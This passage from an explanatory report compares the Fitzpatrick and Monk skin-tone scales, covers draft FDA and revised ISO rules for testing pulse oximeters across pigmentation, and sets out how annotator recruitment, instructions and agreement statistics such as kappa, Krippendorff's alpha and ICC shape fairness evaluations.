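The best reason to keep using the Fitzpatrick scale is that new results can be compared with earlier ones. A company that wants to know whether its new classifier has a smaller gap between groups than the classifiers in *Gender Shades* needs to define those groups the same way. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues note that Fitzpatrick types cannot be converted directly to ITA, and they kept Fitzpatrick in their own study so that its results would be comparable with their laboratory's earlier work. Old images can be relabelled only if someone still has them and is still allowed to use them.

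Doctors also know the Fitzpatrick scale and still use it. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (2025) justifies using it on the grounds that it is common in heart-rate sensor research and that earlier work validated it against melanin, the main pigment in skin. Its researchers recruited at least four people of each type and had a second person check each rating. In *Agreement of consumer wearable pulse oximeters across activity conditions and skin pigmentation* (2026), a trained researcher judged Fitzpatrick types, and a colorimeter was also used to obtain ITA. Weir and colleagues' clustering results are evidence against treating Fitzpatrick type as a measure of colour, but a study that also takes colorimeter readings doesn't have to rely on the type for that.

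Changing scale may not raise agreement, either. *Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, by Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues, provides the most favourable evidence for Monk. It studied 517 adults, born in 44 countries, at dermatology clinics in Rotterdam. Trained investigators rated each person on both scales, and the participants then rated themselves without seeing the investigators' ratings. The weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.91 on Monk and 0.76 on Fitzpatrick. Monk ratings also tracked measured pigmentation more closely, particularly when people rated themselves.

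Some of that advantage comes from how kappa is calculated. This version weights each disagreement by the square of its distance as a fraction of the largest possible distance. A one-step disagreement counts as 1/25 of the maximum on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale but only 1/81 on the ten-point Monk scale, so Monk can score higher even if one-step disagreements are just as common. However, disagreements of three or more steps were more common with Fitzpatrick, and the weighting can't explain that.

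Skin colour varied nearly as much within a Monk shade (average ITA standard deviation 11.8°) as within a Fitzpatrick type (13.7°). If the categories on each scale were evenly spaced and applied well, Monk's ten should be about 40% narrower than Fitzpatrick's six, but they were only 14% narrower.

Other studies have mixed results. Cu and colleagues found equal agreement on both scales. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues tested 52 people and found a correlation of 0.95 between self-reported and observed Fitzpatrick types. But correlation doesn't measure consistent shifts, and eight people rated themselves type I while the experimenters rated only three people that way. Several participants also asked for half-types such as 2.5, which suggests that they found six categories too coarse.

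Some sources of error affect both scales. Weir and colleagues cite an experiment by Cook and colleagues in which the race of the rater and of the person rated changed the labels on both scales, even though the measured lightness stayed the same. Lighting can also distort labels on either scale. The Monk scale makes it clearer what annotators should judge, but using it doesn't remove errors caused by bright photographs or raters' expectations.

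### What regulators ask of pulse oximeters

The most detailed official rules on skin-tone labels concern pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip. Some oximeters are less accurate on darker skin. In its existing guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to include two "darkly pigmented" people in their tests, as Medical Brief reported, and let the manufacturers decide what that meant.

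In January 2025 the FDA published a much stricter draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. It recommends testing at least 150 healthy people and assessing each person's forehead with both the Monk scale and a colorimeter. Manufacturers would group participants by Monk shade (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10), with at least a quarter in each group. At least half of the darkest group should have an individual typology angle (ITA), calculated from the colorimeter readings, of −50° or lower. A study of 150 people would therefore need at least 38 in the darkest group, including at least 19 with an ITA in that range.

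The draft also limits the difference in an oximeter's average error between any two Monk groups to less than 1.5 percentage points when blood oxygen is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The same limits apply to the difference in error across 100 degrees of ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin. A device has to meet both tests, so favourable visual ratings alone would not be enough. The FDA adds that the Monk scale is not a proxy for race or ethnicity, which manufacturers should record separately.

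None of this binds manufacturers yet. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* web page still listed the guidance as a draft in June 2026. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that the trade group AdvaMed has complained that the FDA raised its demands without enough justification, and that AdvaMed and another industry group say the draft departs from the international standard.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since revised that standard too, publishing the third edition of ISO 80601-2-61, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), in April 2026. It requires more participants than the 2017 edition, with a wider spread of skin pigmentation, and lowers the maximum permitted error. Manufacturers must also determine how much a device's error depends on pigmentation. The final draft, which ISO put to a vote in December 2025, defines ITA by the formula given above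 and treats it as a measure of melanin alone.

The group that wrote the ISO method spent about two years comparing ways to measure pigmentation. It preferred ITA for its precision and added the Monk scale because people relate to swatches more easily than to angles (Verkruysse, Rogowitz and colleagues, 2025, *Towards achieving even distributions of participant skin tones*). The swatches help a laboratory recruit the right mix of people and describe them to others, while the colorimeter provides the measurement for the analysis.

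The new rules could change which devices pass. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* reports tests of 34 oximeters on groups of 24 people. Of these devices, 28 met the 2017 ISO standard, 21 met the criteria expected in the new ISO standard, and only one met the expected FDA criteria. More would pass in larger studies, and the FDA draft asks for 150 people. But 18 of the devices could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers selected, so the rules for sorting people by skin tone can affect whether a device reaches patients.

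### Matching the scale to the purpose

The Fitzpatrick scale is the right choice for studying how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, provided the people being labelled are asked how their own skin reacts. It is also a reasonable choice for comparing results with older audits or medical records. An evaluator making such a comparison can label part of the data on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales to get some idea of how results on one would look on the other.

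Monk is the better choice for new photographs, where the target is visible skin colour. It offers more shades for dark skin, people feel better represented by it, and its labels fit measured colour at least slightly better. It is also better for generated images, because Fitzpatrick types are based on how skin reacts to sunlight, and a generated face has no such reaction. When the people are present and the system relies on light, as an oximeter or a camera sensor does, a colorimeter should supply the main label, with Monk as a supplement. The evaluator should name the instrument, because two devices can disagree. In Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues' study, one device measured two people below −50° and the other measured nine.

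Evaluators often merge the categories of either scale into two or three bins, because failure rates for ten small groups are unreliable and annotators who disagree by one shade often still agree on the bin. But merging can hide a model's poor performance on the groups where it performs worst. If Weir and colleagues had split the Monk scale in half, the 38 lesions at shades 8 and 9, where the classifier's scores stood out, would have made up only 25% of a "dark" group of 152.

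A merged group's failure rate also depends on how many faces of each shade it contains. In the face-detector example, let group A be Monk shades 8 to 10, and suppose the detector misses 98 of 700 faces at shade 8, 60 of 200 at shade 9 and 42 of 100 at shade 10. The overall miss rate is 20%, but the rate for the darkest faces is 42%. If another test set has 900 faces at shade 8 and 50 at each of the other two, the same detector, with the same miss rate at each shade, misses 162 of the 1,000 faces, and the gap between groups A and B falls from 10 percentage points to 6.2.

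Binning also leaves labelling errors in place and concentrates them at the boundaries between bins. Diamantidis and colleagues applied the FDA's three groups to their Rotterdam sample and found that 67.1% of the middle group overlapped with the lightest group in measured pigmentation, and 63.0% with the darkest. The lighter ratings from white-light photographs would add to the problem. Of the 38 lesions that Weir and colleagues' raters placed at shade 8 or 9 in person, 27 were at shade 8, the lightest shade in the FDA's darkest group. If the average shift of 0.70 means that seven ratings in ten drop by one shade, half of the 38 would move into the middle group. An evaluator who keeps the original ten-shade labels can move the boundary and check whether the gap remains, which is impossible with only the binned labels.

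## Recruiting and instructing annotators

The labels that annotators choose for images depend partly on who the annotators are, where they live, what the screen shows them and what instructions they get. Many papers leave out some of this information. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that used skin-tone labels, and called the labelling process ambiguous in 41 of them. The faults behind that judgement vary widely in seriousness. Of the 41 papers, 34 did not analyse how uncertain the labels were, but only 10 did not describe the process, 8 did not name the scale and 7 left it unclear who had done the labelling.

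### Experts or crowds

Dermatologists are the obvious choice to assign Fitzpatrick types, but they are too expensive for large datasets. *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations by Experts* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) tested whether crowd workers could replace them. Three dermatologists and crowd workers from two labelling companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, labelled the same 320 textbook photographs of skin conditions.

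Any two of the dermatologists chose the same type for only 50–55% of the photographs, but they came within one type of each other for 92–94%. Two dermatologists' labels correlated at 0.84 to 0.86, and a dermatologist's and a crowd's at 0.83 to 0.88. Groh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference and concluded that crowds can label large datasets reliably.

That conclusion holds better for the Scale AI crowd than for the Centaur Labs crowd. A correlation stays high even if one set of annotators labels every photograph a step too light, and the Centaur Labs crowd matched each dermatologist exactly on only 38–43% of the photographs. Centaur Labs also admitted only workers who had matched expert labels on at least 40% of 25 images, so some of its crowd's agreement with experts came from this selection. The Scale AI crowd did about as well as the dermatologists on every measure,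 but it supplied at least 378 ratings per photograph, far more than anyone would buy for a real dataset.

Crowds did worse on hard images. In a larger collection of 16,577 photographs, the two crowds' labels differed by more than one type for about 9%. On a sample of 70 of these, correlations fell to 0.59–0.66 between dermatologists and to 0.32–0.63 between crowds and dermatologists. Groh and colleagues therefore recommend that experts label the images on which the crowd disagrees, without seeing the crowd's labels.

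Matching an expert who sees the same photograph is also easier than being right about the person. In Weir and colleagues' study, app users matched just over half of the types assigned in the clinic, and their accuracy varied with the lighting and the part of the body.

The most useful kind of expert depends on what the labels are meant to capture. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues wanted labels for skin tone as onlookers perceive it. In a pilot, dermatologists tended to estimate the colour of skin hidden under clothing, as they might in an examination. Photographers judged the skin in the picture and allowed for the lighting, so the main study used five photographers in India and five in the United States.

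Schumann and colleagues also built a set of 1,515 images and 31 videos for training and testing annotators. It shows 19 people who span the Monk scale. The photographers varied the pose and lighting, and took all the pictures of each person within four hours so that a tan could not develop or fade. Monk, a co-author, picked the image that best represented each person's skin tone and approved its label. A second set shows the same people in worse light.

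The ten recruited photographers labelled the well-lit set, then the badly lit set about a week later, with 31 similar pictures mixed in each time. The median label was within one shade of Monk's for 88.9% of the images in India and 83.4% in the United States.

The crowd workers had training in the Monk scale but no other special expertise. They came from India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, and each image received five ratings in each country. Schumann and colleagues measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, so 1 is perfect consistency. Across the images of each person, the ICC ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 depending on the country, and for the badly lit set from 0.82 to 0.95. The median of all 25 ratings was within one shade of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people.

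A high ICC is easier to reach when the people being rated were chosen to span the scale, because their skin tones differ widely. But the crowd workers were nearly as consistent (ICC between 0.875 and 0.91) on 86,809 faces from Open Images, an ordinary scraped dataset in which most people have lighter skin. This is good evidence that trained crowd workers can use the Monk scale consistently.

Their accuracy is less certain. "Within one shade" is a lenient standard, which someone choosing shades at random would meet 28% of the time. The median was 0.78 shades from Monk's label on average, so it was probably one shade off more often than it matched.

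More importantly, the standard was one man's judgement. Agreement with Monk shows that annotators use the scale as he intended. It doesn't show whether a second expert would have chosen the same labels, or whether those labels match the colour an instrument would have measured. If the same lighting misled Monk and the annotators, they would still agree.

### Annotators from different countries

Schumann and colleagues found that crowd workers' ratings differed systematically by country, both on the researchers' own images and on Open Images. Workers within a country were consistent with one another, so each country seems to have its own shared idea of what the shades mean. But the statistical test shows only that the countries differ, and with this many ratings it can detect differences too small to matter.

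Photographers in India and the United States differed greatly in how they labelled one person's skin. Those in India mostly chose shades 3 to 5 and those in the United States mostly chose 5 to 7, in good light and in bad. Monk, who works in the United States, had chosen shade 6. If a single American expert sets the standard, the labels from India count as errors, but they may reflect how people in India see that face. This case is an exception, since only three of the 36 comparisons between the two groups of photographers were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

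Evaluators who recruit through a crowdsourcing platform often get a narrow pool of annotators without intending to. Schumann and colleagues cite research showing that most workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk live in the United States or India and are younger than the general population. The gender and age labels in MIAP all came from annotators in India.

Annotators within one country also differ from each other. Barrett and colleagues recruited annotators in the United States for an experiment described below. In the first round of recruitment, 84% of the annotators were white. The researchers then recruited 12 more people through personal networks, mainly to include more people who were not white. They found no significant link between annotators' own skin tone and the labels they gave, but so few annotators had dark skin that the experiment could easily have missed one.

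If an evaluation is meant to measure how people in a certain place perceive others, the annotators should come from that place. Schumann and colleagues suggest the same for systems that will operate in a known region, though they offer this as a hypothesis. When there is no such region, they advise spreading the ratings over at least five regions.

### How many ratings each image needs

Some datasets rely on very few annotators. The usual number is three per image, according to Schumann and colleagues. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), one annotator assigned Monk shades to all 3,564 people in a dataset of 42,313 images, and two others checked 1,000 of them. In *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, an audit of data for estimating a person's pulse from video, two raters checked a random sample of the subjects in one dataset.

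A single annotator applies the scale consistently, but any personal habit affects every label. Averaging several annotators' ratings reduces the effect of such habits, and the Spearman-Brown formula from psychology predicts by how much.

Suppose ratings vary for two reasons: real differences between the images, with variance T, and random disagreement between annotators, with variance E. The reliability of a single rating, r, is T/(T + E), which is what the ICC estimates. Averaging k independent ratings leaves T unchanged and divides E by k, so the reliability of the average is T/(T + E/k). Writing this in terms of r gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

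reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.5 and five people rate each image, the reliability is 2.5/3, or 0.83. Ten people would raise it to 0.91.

The number of ratings an evaluator needs therefore depends on r, which varies greatly between studies. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales and its implications on healthcare*, Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) had three annotators rate photographs of 90 patients at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. Each annotator was consistent when rating the same image again, but they often disagreed with each other. The ICC for the average of their three ratings was 0.64 on the Monk scale, and inverting the Spearman-Brown formula gives an r of about 0.37 for one annotator. This estimate is rough because the confidence interval for the 0.64 runs from 0.02 to 0.85.

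| Ratings averaged | r = 0.37 (Cu and colleagues) | r = 0.50 | r = 0.82 (Schumann and colleagues' lowest, in bad light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Schumann and colleagues applied the formula to their own ratings and concluded that five ratings, one from each country, are probably enough for good images, and that two from each country are better for difficult ones. They therefore advise collecting ten ratings per image when the images are poor or their quality is unknown. Judging by the last column, the second five ratings would have added little for annotators as consistent as theirs. The advice makes more sense for a pool like Cu and colleagues', where going from five to ten ratings raises the reliability from 0.75 to 0.85.

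Groh and colleagues found the same diminishing returns in practice. They averaged random samples of the Scale AI ratings and compared the results with one dermatologist's labels. The correlation was 0.74 with three ratings, 0.84 with twelve and about 0.86 with 24, levelling off near 0.88. A correlation with an outside standard rises with the square root of reliability, so these figures fit the formula well if r is about 0.45.

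Schumann and colleagues spent about $780,000 on ratings. In the face-detector example, collecting ten ratings for each of the 2,000 faces would take 20,000 ratings. If 1,600 of the faces are well lit and need only five each, the total drops to 12,000. Schumann and colleagues also suggest that people with small budgets keep only well-lit images. This is risky in a fairness test because a detector is likely to fail most often in bad light. If bad light makes faces with dark skin harder to detect than other faces, removing the badly lit images will shrink the gap that the evaluator wants to measure.

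Averaging more ratings reduces random error, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all annotators share. Suppose bright photographs make every annotator choose a shade that is 0.7 too light on average, and each annotator also makes a random error with a standard deviation of one shade. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then 1.22 shades for one annotator and 0.77 for the average of ten, and adding more annotators can't bring it below 0.7.

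The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't reveal such a bias either. If a dim photograph makes every annotator pick a darker shade, the formula treats the result as a real difference between images, so the bias can even raise the reliability. Cu and colleagues may have found another kind of shared bias. Their annotators tended to rate patients closer to the middle of the scale than the patients rated themselves. If annotators in general avoid the ends of the scale, hiring more of them won't correct this. But the patients' ratings may have been the wrong ones, since they rated themselves without a mirror or a photograph.

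When annotators share a bias only within their own country, recruiting from several countries can reduce error more than recruiting more people from one. Suppose the average bias differs between countries with a standard deviation of half a shade, and the random errors are as before. The typical error is then 0.59 shades for ten annotators from one country, 0.52 for fifty from one country, and 0.39 for ten from five countries.

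### What annotators see

Barrett and colleagues tested how the design of the task affects the labels. Each of their 165 annotators rated six images under one of eight conditions, which combined two scales (Fitzpatrick or Monk), two orders (light to dark or dark to light) and two types of image (portraits or medical photographs of skin conditions, which showed at most part of a face). Annotators marked the lightest and darkest plausible tones, rather than a single swatch, on a continuous line with the swatches spaced evenly below it. The width of this range measures each annotator's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between annotators.

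Only the type of image significantly affected agreement, which was higher for portraits. The order of the scale affected individual uncertainty, with annotators generally giving narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar order made people think harder, or that it suited a tool that asked for the lower end of the range first. If the second explanation is right, the effect might disappear in an ordinary task where annotators click on a single swatch.

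The choice between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales made no significant difference to agreement. This evidence is limited because there were only 23 images, and because the continuous line let annotators mark any point between swatches on either scale, so the number of swatches mattered less than usual.

The face in a portrait helps an annotator judge the lighting, but it also shows the person's apparent race, which can influence the choice of shade. Barrett and colleagues point out that annotators may have agreed more about portraits because they relied on the same racial cues. An evaluator who picks the display with the highest agreement might therefore be picking the one that best evokes a shared stereotype.

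Hiding the face can make it harder for annotators to allow for lighting. Schumann and colleagues' crowd workers could do so because they saw a close view of the person and the full picture, with a box around the person. Cu and colleagues' annotators saw only a patch of forehead or cheek, which may be one reason they agreed so much less. They also rated the right cheek 0.3 to 0.4 of a step darker than the forehead, but saw no such difference for the left cheek. Since people's cheeks are usually the same colour, light from one side is the most likely cause. For most photographs, it is probably better to show the whole picture, as long as the instructions deal with race.

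Annotators also should not see how the model performed on an image. Someone who knows that a detector missed a face might take this as a hint that the skin is dark, and the resulting labels would then contribute to the measured performance gap between groups.

### Instructions and screening

Instructions have to specify exactly what annotators should label. "What is this person's skin tone?" could mean the colour in the picture, the colour the skin would have in neutral light, or the colour of skin that is rarely exposed to the sun. Annotators who interpret the question differently will give different labels, even if they all judge colour accurately.

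Two recent sets of instructions take nearly opposite approaches to race. Matias and colleagues gave annotators a ten-page protocol with instructions to judge only visible skin tone and not to infer it from race or lighting. Annotators saw reference photographs for the Monk shades, including examples in poor light, next to the pictures of the person they were labelling. In *DebiasPI* (2025), a study of bias in image generators, the annotators' codebook illustrated skin tones with photographs of public figures and included a map of skin colour by world region. Annotators who see such a map may decide where a person seems to come from and then choose the usual colour for that region, which would make the skin-tone label partly a label for race.

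The *DebiasPI* codebook also had annotators choose among light (Monk shades 1–3), medium (4–6) and dark (7–10) instead of recording a single shade. As a result, nobody can regroup the labels to match the FDA's draft rules for pulse oximeters, which use 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10.

Reference photographs are a good way to reduce one common kind of disagreement. Cu and colleagues' annotators ranked the patients from light to dark in nearly the same order but placed them at different points on the scale, as if each had a different idea of where shade 5 lies. Seeing the same examples of each shade should bring such annotators' ratings closer together. Schumann and colleagues released images of 19 people that are suitable for this, under a licence that allows their use for training annotators but not models.

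It is still uncertain how much detailed instructions help. Matias and colleagues' three annotators used the ten-page protocol and chose the same shade only 38.8% of the time on average, although they were within one shade of each other 88% of the time. Nobody labelled the same faces without the protocol, so its effect on agreement is unknown.

Besides instructions, many teams use practice or screening. Barrett and colleagues had everyone complete a tutorial with feedback before the real task. In Groh and colleagues' study, Centaur Labs checked its workers continually and dropped anyone whose agreement fell to 40% or below over the latest 50 images. This removes people who click at random, since guessing among six skin types gives about 17% agreement. A much higher threshold would be a mistake, because two dermatologists match only about half the time, and it would exclude careful annotators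 who see skin tone differently from the expert who set the test.

Annotators also need a way to say that an image can't be labelled. Schumann and colleagues let theirs mark an image as difficult, or skip it if no skin was visible. Centaur Labs' workers could comment when they thought an image was unsuitable or the existing label was wrong, and they flagged 17 of the 320 textbook photographs. For 12 of these, a worker was confident that the first dermatologist had made a mistake. The second dermatologist and both crowds agreed with the worker in five cases, while in six the second dermatologist agreed with the first.

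## Measuring how far annotators agree

Two annotators can rank every face from light to dark in the same order without ever choosing the same shade. Whether that counts as good agreement depends on the statistic, and researchers who publish group labels use at least six. Most papers report one or two of them and describe the result with a word such as "excellent", so it helps to know what each one measures.

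### Raw agreement and chance

Exact agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. On an ordered scale, researchers often also report agreement within one step, which counts neighbouring labels as a match. Both figures are easy to understand, but neither corrects for matches that occur by chance. Two people who label faces at random, choosing each label equally often, will match on average on half of the faces if there are two labels and on a tenth if there are ten.

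Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each kept their own overall mix of labels but handed them out at random. Suppose two annotators sort 100 faces into groups A and B:

| | Annotator 2 chooses A | Annotator 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chooses A | 45 | 5 | 50 |
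| Annotator 1 chooses B | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of 100 faces. Each uses label A half the time, so by chance both would choose A for 25% of faces and B for another 25%, giving 50% agreement. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

Now suppose group A is rare:

| | Annotator 2 chooses A | Annotator 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chooses A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
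| Annotator 1 chooses B | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They still match on 90 faces. But two people who each choose B 90% of the time would match on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa falls to 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

This drop is a useful warning for an evaluator who compares groups, though some people regard it as a defect of kappa. In the balanced table, the annotators agree on 45 of the 55 faces that at least one of them put in group A. When group A is rare, they agree on only 5 of 15. A failure rate for group A would then be based on ten faces, and half of those would be different if the other annotator had done the labelling.

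In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (Flathers, Smith and colleagues, 2026), two coders labelled the figures in 100 videos that OpenAI's Sora 2 had made from the single word "Depression". They matched on age band 89% of the time and on race only 68%, yet kappa was lower for age (0.38) than for race (0.53). This is because 88% of the figures looked 20 to 30 years old, so the coders would often have matched on age by chance. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 82% for age and 32% for race.

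Flathers and colleagues dropped race from their analysis because annotators' agreement on it was low, but they kept age, which had a lower kappa. That is defensible because their only claim about age is that most of the figures are young adults. The same labels could not support a comparison between figures in their twenties and those in their forties.

Explanations of a low kappa can also go wrong. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of texts about social groups, two annotators had similar raw agreement for body weight (89.6%) and age (90.6%), but kappa was 0.69 for weight and 0.81 for age. The more likely cause is a more lopsided mix of labels for weight, since the published figures imply chance agreement of 66% for weight and 50% for age. The paper instead attributes the lower kappa to the two raters' different base rates, but for a given raw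 agreement and average rate, such a difference lowers chance agreement and so raises kappa.

Researchers often describe kappa values using a scheme by Landis and Koch, in which 0.21–0.40 is "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These boundaries are only a convention. Agreement would be "substantial" in the first table above and "moderate" in the second, although the annotators disagreed equally often in both.

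### Statistics for ordered scales

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between Monk shades 4 and 5 the same as one between shades 1 and 10. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, usually the distance between the two labels or the square of that distance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), which compares judgements by people and by language models, gives it as

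alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between ratings and can treat the categories as ordered, an advantage that *Cross-Examiner* (2025) mentions for its five-point ratings. The expected disagreement comes from all annotators' pooled ratings, so alpha falls when one annotator consistently chooses darker shades than the rest.

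Kendall's W depends only on order. Each annotator's ratings become ranks, and W is 1 if all the annotators rank the people identically, however far apart their actual ratings are. For m annotators and n people without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S adds up the squared differences between each person's total rank and the average total. W can look better than it is when there are few annotators, because three people who rank at random will still average about 0.33.

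The intraclass correlation (ICC) has several versions, and papers don't always make clear which one they used. The Spearman-Brown formula puts all disagreement between annotators into a single variance, E. Telling the versions apart requires separating the variance in annotators' overall levels (B) from the remaining disagreement, which is still called E. If T is the variance from real differences between people, the ICC for absolute agreement is T/(T + B + E) for one annotator and T/(T + (B + E)/k) for the average of k annotators. The ICC for consistency leaves out B, so an annotator who rates everyone two shades too dark doesn't lower it.

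An evaluator who labels each image with one person's rating needs the agreement figure for a single annotator. The figure for an average of several ratings applies only if each final label is an average of that many ratings.

### The same ratings as "fair" and "excellent"

The three annotators in Matias and colleagues' *Skin Tone in the Wild* matched exactly on only 38.8% of people and came within one shade on 88%. Their Krippendorff's alpha was still 0.935 and their ICC (consistency version) was 0.939, which the paper calls excellent agreement.

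These figures are compatible. If 38.8% of pairs match and 88% are within one step, then 49.2% are exactly one step apart and 12% are further apart. If all of that 12% are two steps apart, the average squared distance is 0.492 × 1 + 0.12 × 4, or 0.97. The expected disagreement depends on how the researchers chose the 1,000 people, and they took 100 from each shade. If ratings are spread evenly over ten shades, two ratings picked at random from the pool have an average squared distance of 16.5. Alpha is therefore about 1 − 0.97/16.5, or 0.94, almost exactly the published value.

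Plain kappa suggests much weaker agreement. With ten equally common shades, chance agreement is about 10%, so kappa is roughly (0.388 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.32, which is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

The even spread of people across shades also raised alpha a great deal, much as the choice of people raised Schumann and colleagues' ICCs. If the annotators had disagreed just as often about a sample spread evenly over shades 3 to 6, the expected squared distance would have been 2.5 and alpha about 0.61. Sampling every shade equally is a sensible check that annotators can use the whole scale, but people at shades 1, 9 and 10 are scarce in the full *Skin Tone in the Wild* dataset, so alpha for the whole dataset would probably be lower than 0.935.

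Which figure matters more, 38.8% or 0.935, depends on the evaluation. A plot of a detector's failure rate against skin tone can still show a trend if labels are off by one shade. Separate failure rates for each of the ten shades need exact labels, and about six people in ten would be in a different group if another annotator had labelled them.

### Three annotators and 90 patients

Cu and colleagues' study of hospital patients in San Francisco shows an even wider range of results from one set of ratings. Each of the three annotators rated every patient's forehead, left cheek and right cheek three times on each scale.

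| Statistic | Fitzpatrick | Monk |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| ICC, average of three annotators | 0.66 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.87) | 0.64 (0.02 to 0.85) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Weighted kappa, annotators 1 and 2 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Weighted kappa, annotators 1 and 3 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Weighted kappa, annotators 2 and 3 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

An invented example produces much the same pattern. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 both give five patients the shades 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, while annotator 3 gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. All three rank the patients identically, so W is 1, but annotator 3's constant shift of three shades lowers the other measures wherever those ratings are included. The ICC is 0.71 for the average of the three annotators and 0.45 for one annotator, and alpha, using squared distances, is 0.30. Weighted kappa, also with squared distances, is 1 for annotators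 1 and 2 but 0.31 for either of them with annotator 3.

The real annotators probably differed in a similar way, since both of the weaker pairs include annotator 3. One possible cause is that the annotators worked on their own computers, and nobody standardised the screens. A dim screen could make every patient look darker to one annotator without changing how that annotator ranked them.

W was also high because Cu and colleagues averaged each annotator's ratings for a patient before ranking the patients, which removed much of the random error. W also makes agreement look slightly stronger than the average rank correlation between pairs of annotators does. With three annotators, W values of 0.90 and 0.85 correspond to average correlations of about 0.85 and 0.78.

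Alpha and the ICC differ mainly because the ICC here is for the average of three annotators' ratings. For a single annotator, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an ICC of about 0.39 on the Fitzpatrick scale, close to the 0.37 for Monk. Both are close to the alpha of 0.41, which also reflects how well one annotator's rating can replace another's.

The intervals start at 0.02 because this version of the ICC treats the three annotators as a sample from all the annotators the researchers might have hired. Although ninety patients are enough to estimate fairly well how much patients vary, three people give hardly any idea of how much annotators' levels vary, so the average of another three annotators might be anywhere from nearly useless to quite reliable.

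Cu and colleagues made the ICC their main measure and described agreement between annotators as moderate to low. Had they reported only W, they could have called agreement excellent. Their description is the better one for most evaluations. If the groups have fixed boundaries, such as Monk shades 8 to 10, annotators who tend to choose darker shades will put different patients in the dark group from those who tend to choose lighter ones. W would be enough if one annotator labelled every patient and the evaluator compared the darkest third with the lightest third.

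### Annotators against the patients themselves

The patients rated themselves using printed copies of both scales, and the annotators tended to place them closer to the middle than they placed themselves. Cu and colleagues subtracted each patient's self-rating from the annotators' average and correlated the difference with the self-rating. The correlation was −0.82 on the Fitzpatrick scale and −0.84 on the Monk scale. The researchers suggest that annotators avoid the ends of a scale.

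Some of this correlation arises because the patient's own rating is also used to calculate the difference. Suppose two patients' correct shades are 4 and 6, and the annotators rate both correctly, but the patients mistakenly choose 2 and 8. The annotators' rating minus the patient's is then +2 for the patient who chose the lighter shade and −2 for the one who chose the darker shade, even though the annotators pulled neither rating towards the middle. If the two sets of ratings were unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation would still be about −0.71.

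The reported correlations are stronger than that, so the annotators' averages probably did cover a narrower range than the patients' ratings. But averaging many noisy ratings narrows their range anyway. Plotting the difference between the two ratings against their average is a fairer check, because it produces no slope when both are equally spread out. Cu and colleagues drew these Bland-Altman plots but based their main argument on the correlations.

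They also fitted a regression that allowed for the part of the face and the annotators' confidence. The coefficients on self-report were −0.73 for Fitzpatrick and −0.82 for Monk, which they describe as annotators giving lighter scores to patients who rated themselves darker. But the outcome in this regression again seems to be the annotators' score minus the patient's own rating, not the annotators' score itself. If so, annotators gave darker scores to patients who rated themselves darker, but only by about 0.27 of a Fitzpatrick type or 0.18 of a Monk shade for each step in the patient's own rating.

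The patients' and annotators' ratings of skin tone are only weakly related, and it isn't clear which are less accurate. The patients, who had no mirror or photograph, may have judged their hands or arms, while the annotators judged patches of the face. The lighting also varied between hospital rooms. Without a colorimeter reading, we can't tell whether the annotators compressed the scale or the patients exaggerated.

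### Agreement on gender, age and race

Annotators usually agree well on perceived gender, but agreement on age and race varies much more. Most of the recent agreement figures come from generated images.

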